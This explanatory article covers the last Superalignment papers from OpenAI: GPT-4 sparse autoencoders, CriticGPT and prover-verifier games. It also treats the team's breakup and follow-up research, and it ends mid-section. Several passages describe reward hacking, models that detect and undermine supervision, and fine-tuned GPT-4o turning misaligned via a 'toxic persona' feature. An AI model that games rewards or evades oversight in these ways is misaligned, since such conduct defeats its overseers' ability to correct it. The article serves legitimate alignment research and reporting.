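# The last papers of OpenAI's Superalignment team, June to July 2024

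## The Superalignment team, its end in May 2024 and where the authors went

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, formed the Superalignment research team in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). Both resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team within days.

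Three papers from the team's subgroups came out over the following two months. On 6 June, the Interpretability subgroup published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which described a way of breaking the internal activity of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 into millions of separate patterns, in the hope that people can recognise them as concepts. On 27 June, the scalable oversight subgroup published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which presented CriticGPT, a model that reviews computer code to help people find mistakes. On 17 July, the Games subgroup published *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), for which it trained a large model to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model could check.

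### What the team was for

Sutskever and Leike set out the team's purpose in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). They thought that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade and might disempower humanity or drive it extinct. Nobody had a way of steering such a system. They aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years, starting from a specific worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers used to turn language models into useful assistants.

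In RLHF, a developer samples several answers to the same question from a language model that has already learned to predict text, and paid contractors compare the answers. Human comparisons are slow to gather, and the later training requires judging a very large number of answers, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. The reward model usually gives each answer a score r, and the developer models the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model to produce more answers that the reward model scores highly,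 usually with a penalty for changing too much.

RLHF depends on the contractors judging answers correctly. McAleese and colleagues explain that it takes advantage of the fact that judging an answer is typically faster and easier than writing an ideal one. They expected this advantage to disappear once even seasoned experts could no longer reliably tell whether an answer was good. Suppose a model writes a program with a subtle security hole, and a contractor misses the hole and rates the program highly. The reward model then learns to score such programs highly. One such mistake does little harm, but reinforcement learning strongly favors whatever scores well, so if many contractors miss the same kind of flaw, training can lead the model to produce it. Kirchner and colleagues use the terms "goodharting" and "reward hacking" for the general problem of a model overfitting to an imperfect stand-in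 for what people want.

McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that human rating had already begun to fail. Citing models' performance on PhD-level science questions, they concluded that typical people could no longer evaluate model output consistently without help. This is a much weaker claim than the forecast behind the team, which was that even human experts would be unable to do the job. In a footnote to the team's announcement, Sutskever and Leike added that other assumptions might break too. A model might generalise badly once it is in use, or it might learn to detect supervision during training and undermine it.

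Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI outputs they could not reliably judge alone, usually with assistance from another AI. In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. In critique, a model lists the problems with an answer and a person decides whether the criticisms are valid. The aim is to make the human judge more accurate rather than to have a model correct its own work. Before the 2024 papers, the evidence for these methods was limited. McAleese and colleagues point out that many of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Results were also mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debate did not make time-limited human judges more accurate, while Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the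 wrong answer.

Besides helping raters, the team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to do the rest of the work. To trust such a system, they would need a training method that worked beyond the limits of human judgement and ways to check the resulting model, including an automated search for problems in its internals. They also planned to test the whole procedure on deliberately misaligned models. CriticGPT and the prover-verifier games relate to the training method, while sparse autoencoders relate to the search of the internals, which has the advantage that nobody has to judge the model by what it writes. McAleese and colleagues chose code as the subject for CriticGPT partly because an automated alignment researcher would presumably spend much of its time programming.

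### The promise of computing power

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power that the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for Fortune, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Kahn cited half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said that the team relied on the company's ordinary quarterly allocation, and that senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. One source said that OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

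The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Kahn's sources also said Sutskever played no role in directing the team after November 2023, so Leike would have been running it alone for its last half year.

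OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but it did reply to a group of US senators who had asked about the 20% in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in August 2024 that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the senators the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years.

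Kwon's phrase "safety-related research" is broader than either description in the 2023 announcement. At the top, OpenAI promised the compute to "this effort" directly after introducing the team. Further down, it promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could keep the promise as Kwon stated it and still give the Superalignment team very little, so the reply does not really answer what Kahn's sources alleged. A daily.dev summary of a later New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, puts the team's share at 1–2%. This figure is second-hand but fits Kahn's reporting.

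Whatever share of OpenAI's compute the team received, it was enough to train a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues describe an ideal experiment, with a separate round of RLHF data collection for each setting of their critic, but call it prohibitively expensive. They do not connect this with the dispute over the 20%, and a well-supplied team might not have been able to run an experiment of that size either.

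### The departures of May 2024

On Tuesday 14 May Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and within hours Leike posted "I resigned" (Hetzner, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, 2024). Kahn dates Leike's resignation to that Friday, when Leike gave his reasons. Sutskever did not complain publicly, and said he was confident that OpenAI would safely build artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person in every area).

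*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes posts in which Leike described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". According to Silicon Republic, Leike wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring and alignment among the neglected subjects.

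That same Friday, 17 May, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it as a separate unit, a statement reproduced in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). The company reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people by Kahn's count. John Schulman, another co-founder, became scientific lead for alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. On Saturday, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in a public note, covered in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), that stressed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more weight on testing the models it was then developing than on theories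 about how to make later ones safe.

Critics were unpersuaded, including the law professor Peter Salib. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), he argued that a company that had called its own work an existential threat ten months earlier could not responsibly disband the team working on that threat, however much it had learned in between. His argument has force against disbanding the team but is less relevant to the research itself, some of which continued.

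### Dating the three papers

The papers appeared after the team broke up, but details in them show that the work had begun before then and that some of the authors were still at OpenAI when the papers came out.

Leike's farewell post, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Executive Jan Leike Resigns, Cites Safety Concerns, Sam Altman Responds*, lists the team's achievements and ends with the remark that more was "coming out soon". In an appendix, Kirchner and colleagues print the instructions they gave their model before each maths problem, which include the line "Current date: 2024-02-05". The template is specific to this experiment, so the work was very probably under way by about February, although the date is not a record of when the experiment ran. They also ran a month-long pilot study with human judges before the main one. For CriticGPT, data collection alone "ran for several months", so that project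 started well before the middle of May.

All three groups were still working on their manuscripts after OpenAI had dissolved the team. The clearest evidence is in the acknowledgements of Gao and colleagues, who thank Leike and Sutskever for leading the team and David Farhi for supporting the work after the two had left. The reference lists also include the dates when the researchers last consulted web pages. Gao and colleagues did so on 21 and 24 May, Kirchner and colleagues on 20 and 29 May, and McAleese and colleagues as late as 12 June.

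Many of the authors were still OpenAI employees at publication. By convention, researchers who have changed jobs have a footnote such as "Work done while at OpenAI". In the CriticGPT paper, only Leike of the six authors has one. In the prover-verifier paper, Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda have one, while Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and Nat McAleese do not. The sparse autoencoder paper has no such footnotes, but this is weak evidence that its authors were still at OpenAI, because they include Sutskever and Leike, who had certainly left. Leo Gao did give an OpenAI address for correspondence.

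### The authors and their later careers

The three papers have eighteen authors in total, and only Leike is on all three. Gao, Kirchner, Chen and Leike had earlier worked together on the team's best-known paper, from December 2023, about using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Gao, Henk Tillman, Gabriel Goh and Jeffrey Wu had worked with Sutskever and Leike on a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in another model.

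On the sparse autoencoder paper, Gao wrote the training code and ran most of the scaling experiments, Tom Dupré la Tour built the rival methods for comparison, Tillman worked on explaining what the model's features respond to, and Wu managed the core researchers. Goh proposed the method's central rule, and Rajan Troll and Alec Radford advised. On CriticGPT, McAleese managed the group and ran many of the early experiments, and Michael Pokorny, who publishes as Rai, produced the first results that motivated the project. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe ran much of the data collection, Evgenia Nitishinskaya trained the critic models, and Maja Trębacz devised the search procedure that lengthens their critiques. Kirchner and Chen contributed equally to the prover-verifier paper and tossed a coin to decide whose name went first.

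Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 Sutskever had founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and Leike was working for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Later that month Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named Kirchner, Wu and Burda among other safety researchers who had left, but did not say where they went. It is not established where most of the eighteen work as of late 2026.

| Author | Paper | Position at OpenAI | Next known employer |
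|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Sparse autoencoders | Announced departure 14 May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence (founder) |
| Jan Leike | All three | Announced resignation 14 May 2024 | Anthropic, by August 2024 |
| Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards | Prover-verifier games | Left before the paper of 17 July 2024 | Not established |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Prover-verifier games | Left by 26 August 2024, probably after the paper | Not established |
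| Jeffrey Wu | Sparse autoencoders | Left by 26 August 2024 | Not established |
| Nat McAleese | CriticGPT, prover-verifier games | Apparently still there in July 2024 | Not established |
| Yining Chen | Prover-verifier games | Apparently still there in July 2024 | Not established |
| Michael Pokorny, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Maja Trębacz | CriticGPT | Apparently still there in June 2024 | Not established |
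| Leo Gao | Sparse autoencoders | Still there in June 2024 | Not established |
| Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman, Gabriel Goh, Rajan Troll, Alec Radford | Sparse autoencoders | Listed under OpenAI in June 2024 | Not established |

Others left OpenAI too. Schulman, whom OpenAI had put in charge of alignment research in May, joined Anthropic in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 were left. This is one former employee's estimate, and it includes people outside the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" but could not speak for everyone's reasons. He added that some of the safety researchers who stayed had moved to other teams at OpenAI where they could work on similar projects. An OpenAI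 spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

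## Finding features in GPT-4 with sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which later layers use. Researchers can try to find out what the model is representing by taking one number (one neuron) at a time and collecting the passages that make it large, but this seldom works. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) explains that neurons activate in unpredictable patterns and seem to represent many concepts at once. They are also active on every input, although only a small fraction of all concepts is relevant to any given passage.

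Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed the superposition hypothesis as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, a model can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the few features active at that moment, and each neuron contributes to many features.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network meant to recover those directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector x, computes a value for each of its latents, of which there may be millions, and sets all but a few to zero. Its decoder stores one direction per latent, multiplies each direction by its latent's value, and adds the results to get a rebuilt vector x̂. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. They hope that, with so few latents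 active at once, the best way to rebuild the vector is to give each real feature its own latent.

### From the L1 penalty to TopK

The design that Gao and colleagues set out to improve came from Bricken and colleagues (2023):

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here z is the list of latent values, W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the latent values, and it pushes most latents to zero.

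The penalty depends on how large the latents are, though it is meant to limit how many are active. Suppose only one latent is active, its direction has length one, and the value a would rebuild x perfectly. If the latent's actual value is z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. The latent's value is therefore always too small. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but shrinks their values more, and researchers have to find a good setting by trial and error.

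Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and used a rule from Makhzani and Frey (2013) instead:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Researchers choose k directly, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. To check whether this removed the shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the latent values that best reconstructed x. These values were larger on average than the encoder's in ReLU autoencoders, but not in TopK autoencoders.

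TopK also reconstructed activations better than ReLU for the same number of active latents, and its advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed another solution to the problems of the L1 penalty, an autoencoder that determines which latents are active separately from how active they are. With 32,768 latents, this design and TopK were about equal on reconstruction.

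### Keeping latents alive

Large autoencoders waste much of their capacity on dead latents, which stop activating during training. A latent that never activates has no effect on the reconstruction, so ordinary training gives it no signal that could revive it. To reduce this problem, Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first responds to the direction it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains the most promising dead latents (typically 512 of them) to reconstruct the error left by the active latents, x − x̂. This loss increased training compute by only about 10%.

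Without any remedy, up to 90% of latents were dead in a test on GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller OpenAI model. With both remedies, 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4. These figures show that dead latents were a large problem, but they don't measure exactly how much the remedies helped, because they come from different models and autoencoder sizes.

Anthropic had announced a similar result for its model Claude 3 Sonnet a few weeks earlier, as Willison (2024) noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* on the day of OpenAI's release. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's autoencoder were alive. OpenAI's autoencoder had about half as many latents, but roughly 15 million of them were alive. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. The comparison favors OpenAI's training method,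 but it doesn't show whose features are easier to understand.

### How the error falls with size

Gao and colleagues expressed reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation vector, so 0 is perfect and 1 is useless. They trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 until the error stopped falling, and fitted a formula for n latents with k active at a time:

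L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the number of latents, n, grows, but the second does not depend on n, so it sets a floor on the error. With k = 32, this floor is about 0.20. Increasing the number of latents 128-fold, from 131,072 to 16.8 million, cuts the first term from about 0.22 to 0.10 and the total error from 0.42 to 0.30. If the formula held that far, a billion latents would still leave an error of about 0.25.

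The floor surprised the researchers, because a large enough autoencoder can in principle rebuild any vector exactly. Their best guess is that part of the activations has little structure, like random noise. Allowing more active latents lowers the floor only slightly, to about 0.17 at k = 256.

The formula describes autoencoders at convergence. The 16-million-latent run stopped before that point because computing power ran out, so the figure of 0.30 is a prediction for a finished run of that size. The number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as n to the power 0.65, so an autoencoder with 128 times as many latents needs about 23 times as much text, and more computation per token. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

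### Four measures of quality

Low reconstruction error does not guarantee useful features. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could rebuild every vector using one latent for each, and reveal nothing about the model. So they tried four other measures, mostly on GPT-2 small.

Gao and colleagues measured downstream loss on both models by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how well the language model still predicted text. Earlier work had scored this against "zero ablation", in which researchers delete the activations altogether. The GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2% on that scale, but deleting the activations damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to measure how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction,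 which was 10% of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4. This measure is much more informative. By it, the autoencoder loses a good deal of what separates GPT-4 from a considerably weaker model.

The second measure tests whether an autoencoder has found features that people would expect. The researchers collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in a particular language or whether a person is alive, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each answer. TopK latents generally did better than ReLU latents, and both did much better than single numbers from the raw activations. On GPT-4, scores improved during training even though the researchers did not train the autoencoder on the tasks. But the measure is noisy and depends on the researchers' assumptions about which features are natural.

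Explainability was harder to test. People who look only at a latent's strongest examples tend to choose explanations that are too broad. In one earlier case, a unit responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the broader explanation "stop" got a high score. Gao and colleagues automatically described each latent as a set of short token patterns, then checked how many of the real activations the patterns predicted and how many of the predictions were false. On GPT-2 small, the patterns predicted over 1.5 times as many activations for TopK as for ReLU, with slightly more false predictions. The method takes little compute but cannot describe anything more complex than a token pattern.

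Finally, the researchers removed latents one at a time from GPT-2 small and measured how widely the model's predictions changed over 16 tokens. If a latent matches a real feature, removing it should affect only a few possible next words. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the predictions, compared with 60% for removing one of the raw activation numbers.

Increasing the total number of latents generally improved all of these measures. Increasing the number active at once (k) made removals more targeted but token patterns less accurate. At k = 512, close to the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's activation vector, many latents were active so often that they were hard to interpret.

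### What the features looked like

OpenAI published a viewer for the features, including one that responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Gao and colleagues found GPT-4 features that activated on the same concept in several languages or on technical ideas such as algebraic rings. In GPT-2 small they found a profanity feature, and setting it to negative values made the model swear much less.

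They did not present these examples as typical. A large fraction of latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear concept. OpenAI added that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid, and that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. The training passages were only 64 tokens long, perhaps too short for GPT-4's most interesting behavior to appear. TopK also forces every token to use the same number of latents, however simple or complicated its context.

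### Tests against simpler methods

Gao and colleagues left practical applications largely to later work. In 2025 several groups tried some, and the results were disappointing.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on autoencoder latents with ordinary methods under difficult conditions. Probes are simple classifiers that detect a property of the text from a model's activations. The latent-based probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough conventional method for comparison.

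In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a test on a safety task, detecting harmful requests. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that were absent from the probes' training data. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect. A single latent could not fit even the training examples, and about 20 latents could fit them but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only half the gap. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations also did worse than one on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, while keeping them as a tool. The two projects are not fully independent,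 since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that probing is the wrong test. Marks argued that even if an autoencoder broke activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalize better to new data than an ordinary probe. Marks thought autoencoders were better used to let a person choose which concepts a classifier may rely on when no labelled data can separate them. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the decision rested on several failed applications, and that a large gap on a task like harmful intent still meant the autoencoder had missed the right concepts. Marks's objection is sound for a perfect autoencoder, but it does not explain the information lost in reconstruction, which is a defect of the autoencoders.

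*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends autoencoders on different grounds. The negative results concern concepts researchers had already chosen, where a method trained on labelled examples has an obvious advantage. An autoencoder may still be valuable when nobody knows in advance which concept matters. The DeepMind team largely accepted this. It had used latents to find formatting quirks in its own dataset, although it thought simpler methods would probably have found them too.

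### Tracing emergent misalignment

OpenAI's later research is the best example of such a discovery. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to look for the cause. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after the harmful training and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most. They then added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see which produced misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

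The most important of these latents responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misaligned behavior. The latent also gave early warning of misalignment, because its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

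Wang and colleagues called the project a "positive update" on sparse autoencoders. They had the impression that sparse autoencoders were quicker to work with than simpler techniques, but did not measure this. They also admitted that the case was fairly easy, because they already knew about the misbehavior, could trigger it reliably and had changed the model only briefly. When they ranked latents without using the misalignment questions, the persona latents still ranked in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognize their importance.

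Others have since built on the method. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* studies the latents that became less active after the training that caused misalignment, and finds several linked to a helpful assistant persona. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, 2025) continues the work at OpenAI. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a control model trained on harmless data from the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone cancel out.

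A remaining weakness is that Wang and colleagues selected their latents by looking at models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists, which is better evidence that the directions cause misalignment rather than just describe it afterward.

### Doubts about the benchmarks

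Researchers can only improve autoencoders if they can tell good ones from bad, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that they often cannot. In it, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders with one part, such as the directions of the latents, fixed or restricted to random values. These autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones, though they should have been much worse. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing a model's factual associations.

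In a second experiment, they generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of four designs found only 7–9% of them, even though every design reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data. That is an error of about 0.29 on the scale used by Gao and colleagues, almost exactly what Gao's formula predicts for 16.8 million latents at k = 32. An autoencoder can therefore score well on this scale and still miss most of the features.

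TopK was the exception. It found 43% of the features in this setting and 99.9% when all features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this result to its strict limit on active latents. BatchTopK, one of the designs that failed, relaxes that limit by sharing the active latents across a batch of tokens. This removes a restriction that Gao and colleagues had considered a flaw. The artificial data had only 100 dimensions and followed the superposition hypothesis exactly, so TopK's advantage may not carry over to a real language model.

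*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two of its measures could get worse the longer an autoencoder trained, and Chanin advises against using either. The most reliable measure was a version of probing that used 113 datasets, but even this had difficulty distinguishing variants of the same design. Gao and colleagues used 61 tasks in their probing measure and had already called it noisy.

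The newest criticism, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), concerns extremely large activations at a few places in a model. Gao and colleagues had seen these in GPT-2 small at the first token of a passage, where activation vectors were over ten times their usual length. They scaled all vectors to the same length before training, which reduces the influence of such outliers.

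### Models built to be readable

A sparse autoencoder shows what a model represents at one point in its network, but not how the model computes it. Leo Gao, who was still at OpenAI in November 2025, went on to study that computation with colleagues in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the connections between units) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They removed everything a model did not need for a given task, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of equal ability.

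The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

A circuit for nested lists allowed a stronger test. The circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability when given very long lists.

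These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the leading models. To partly get around this, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder. In early tests on a four-layer model, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model also changed which mark the ordinary model produced.

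It is still unclear how faithfully such circuits describe what a model does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues say their way of removing units tests this imperfectly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights, but cites a post from the same year with a warning in its title that the circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

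## CriticGPT, a model trained to help people find bugs

While the Interpretability subgroup studied GPT-4's internals, the scalable oversight subgroup worked on checking its output. CriticGPT is a GPT-4 model that reads a question and the code written to answer it, then writes a critique that lists problems and quotes the passage each one refers to. OpenAI built it to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers.

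McAleese and colleagues give the example of a Python function that should open files inside a directory called "/safedir" and refuse all others. ChatGPT's version works out the full path of the requested file and checks whether it begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and pointed out that a user could get around it with a similarly named directory. For example, "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" passes the check but lies in a different directory. CriticGPT also warned about symlinks, which are files that redirect to another location. It recommended os.path.commonpath, a Python function that compares whole directory names. This fixes the first problem but not the second, which requires the program to follow any links before checking the path.

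The same critique included weaker comments, such as a complaint that the function opens files only for reading. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated how serious these were. In another of their examples, a review of encryption code, at least one comment describes a bug that does not exist.

### Earlier critics for summaries

OpenAI had tried the idea two years before on an easier task. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, the model's critiques raised the share of readers who spotted the intended flaw from 27% to 45%, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice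 flaws* (2022).

The work by Saunders and colleagues was a proof of concept, since people can judge a summary in about ten minutes without help. Their models were better at predicting whether an answer had a flaw than at describing it, and they found no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models. A model that can't explain the problems it detects is of limited use to a human judge. These models were trained by imitation, whereas CriticGPT was trained with RLHF and reviewed code from real requests to ChatGPT.

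### Why contractors inserted bugs

Most of CriticGPT's training data came from a process called tampering. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, added subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. They could test their bugs on a critic model, and OpenAI asked them to make sure that the model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both researchers and models.

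The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it was overall. As in ordinary RLHF, OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall rankings, and trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

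Tampering matters because critiques are hard to judge when nobody knows what is wrong with the code. A contractor may prefer a critique for its style, or believe an obscure claim that they can't check. They may also fail to notice a serious bug that every critique missed. Many of ChatGPT's answers have no serious bug, so a critic learns little from them. With a known bug, the contractor can check whether each critique mentions it. Contractors agreed more often on this question than on the others, and a known bug also made them agree more about which critique was better overall.

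McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on comparisons of unaltered code. These critics did much worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs, probably because the contractors' disagreements had produced a worse reward model. GPT-4 replaced the human raters in this test, so the evidence is less direct than the main results.

The disadvantage of tampering is that people make different mistakes from language models. The inserted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to spot, and CriticGPT learned to leave many types of error out of its critiques because they were rarely inserted. McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to insert the bugs instead, which should give more natural mistakes.

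The researchers also used the tampered code to revisit the gap that Saunders and colleagues had found. They trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untouched code, expecting these to show how much a model could detect without having to explain it. But critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. The classifier was clearly a poor measure of what the model could detect, so the researchers left the question open.

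*Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) trained a small critic, with 7 billion parameters, on critiques gathered from several models instead of bug descriptions written by people. On CriticBench, a test of critique ability, the critic scored 75.66%, compared with 78.75% for GPT-4.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

A critique with more claims is more likely to identify the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT cautious, with far fewer false claims than ChatGPT but sometimes less complete critiques of natural bugs. The researchers therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that produces longer critiques without retraining the model.

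CriticGPT starts every quotation with the same marker. If the researchers add this marker to the end of a critique, the model has to quote another passage and comment on it. The search begins with four critiques. In each of three rounds, the reward model picks the best two critiques, and the procedure adds the marker to both and samples four continuations of each, which gives eight new critiques. The total is 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates, which McAleese and colleagues write as 4 × [2 × 3 + 1].

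The final critique is the candidate with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

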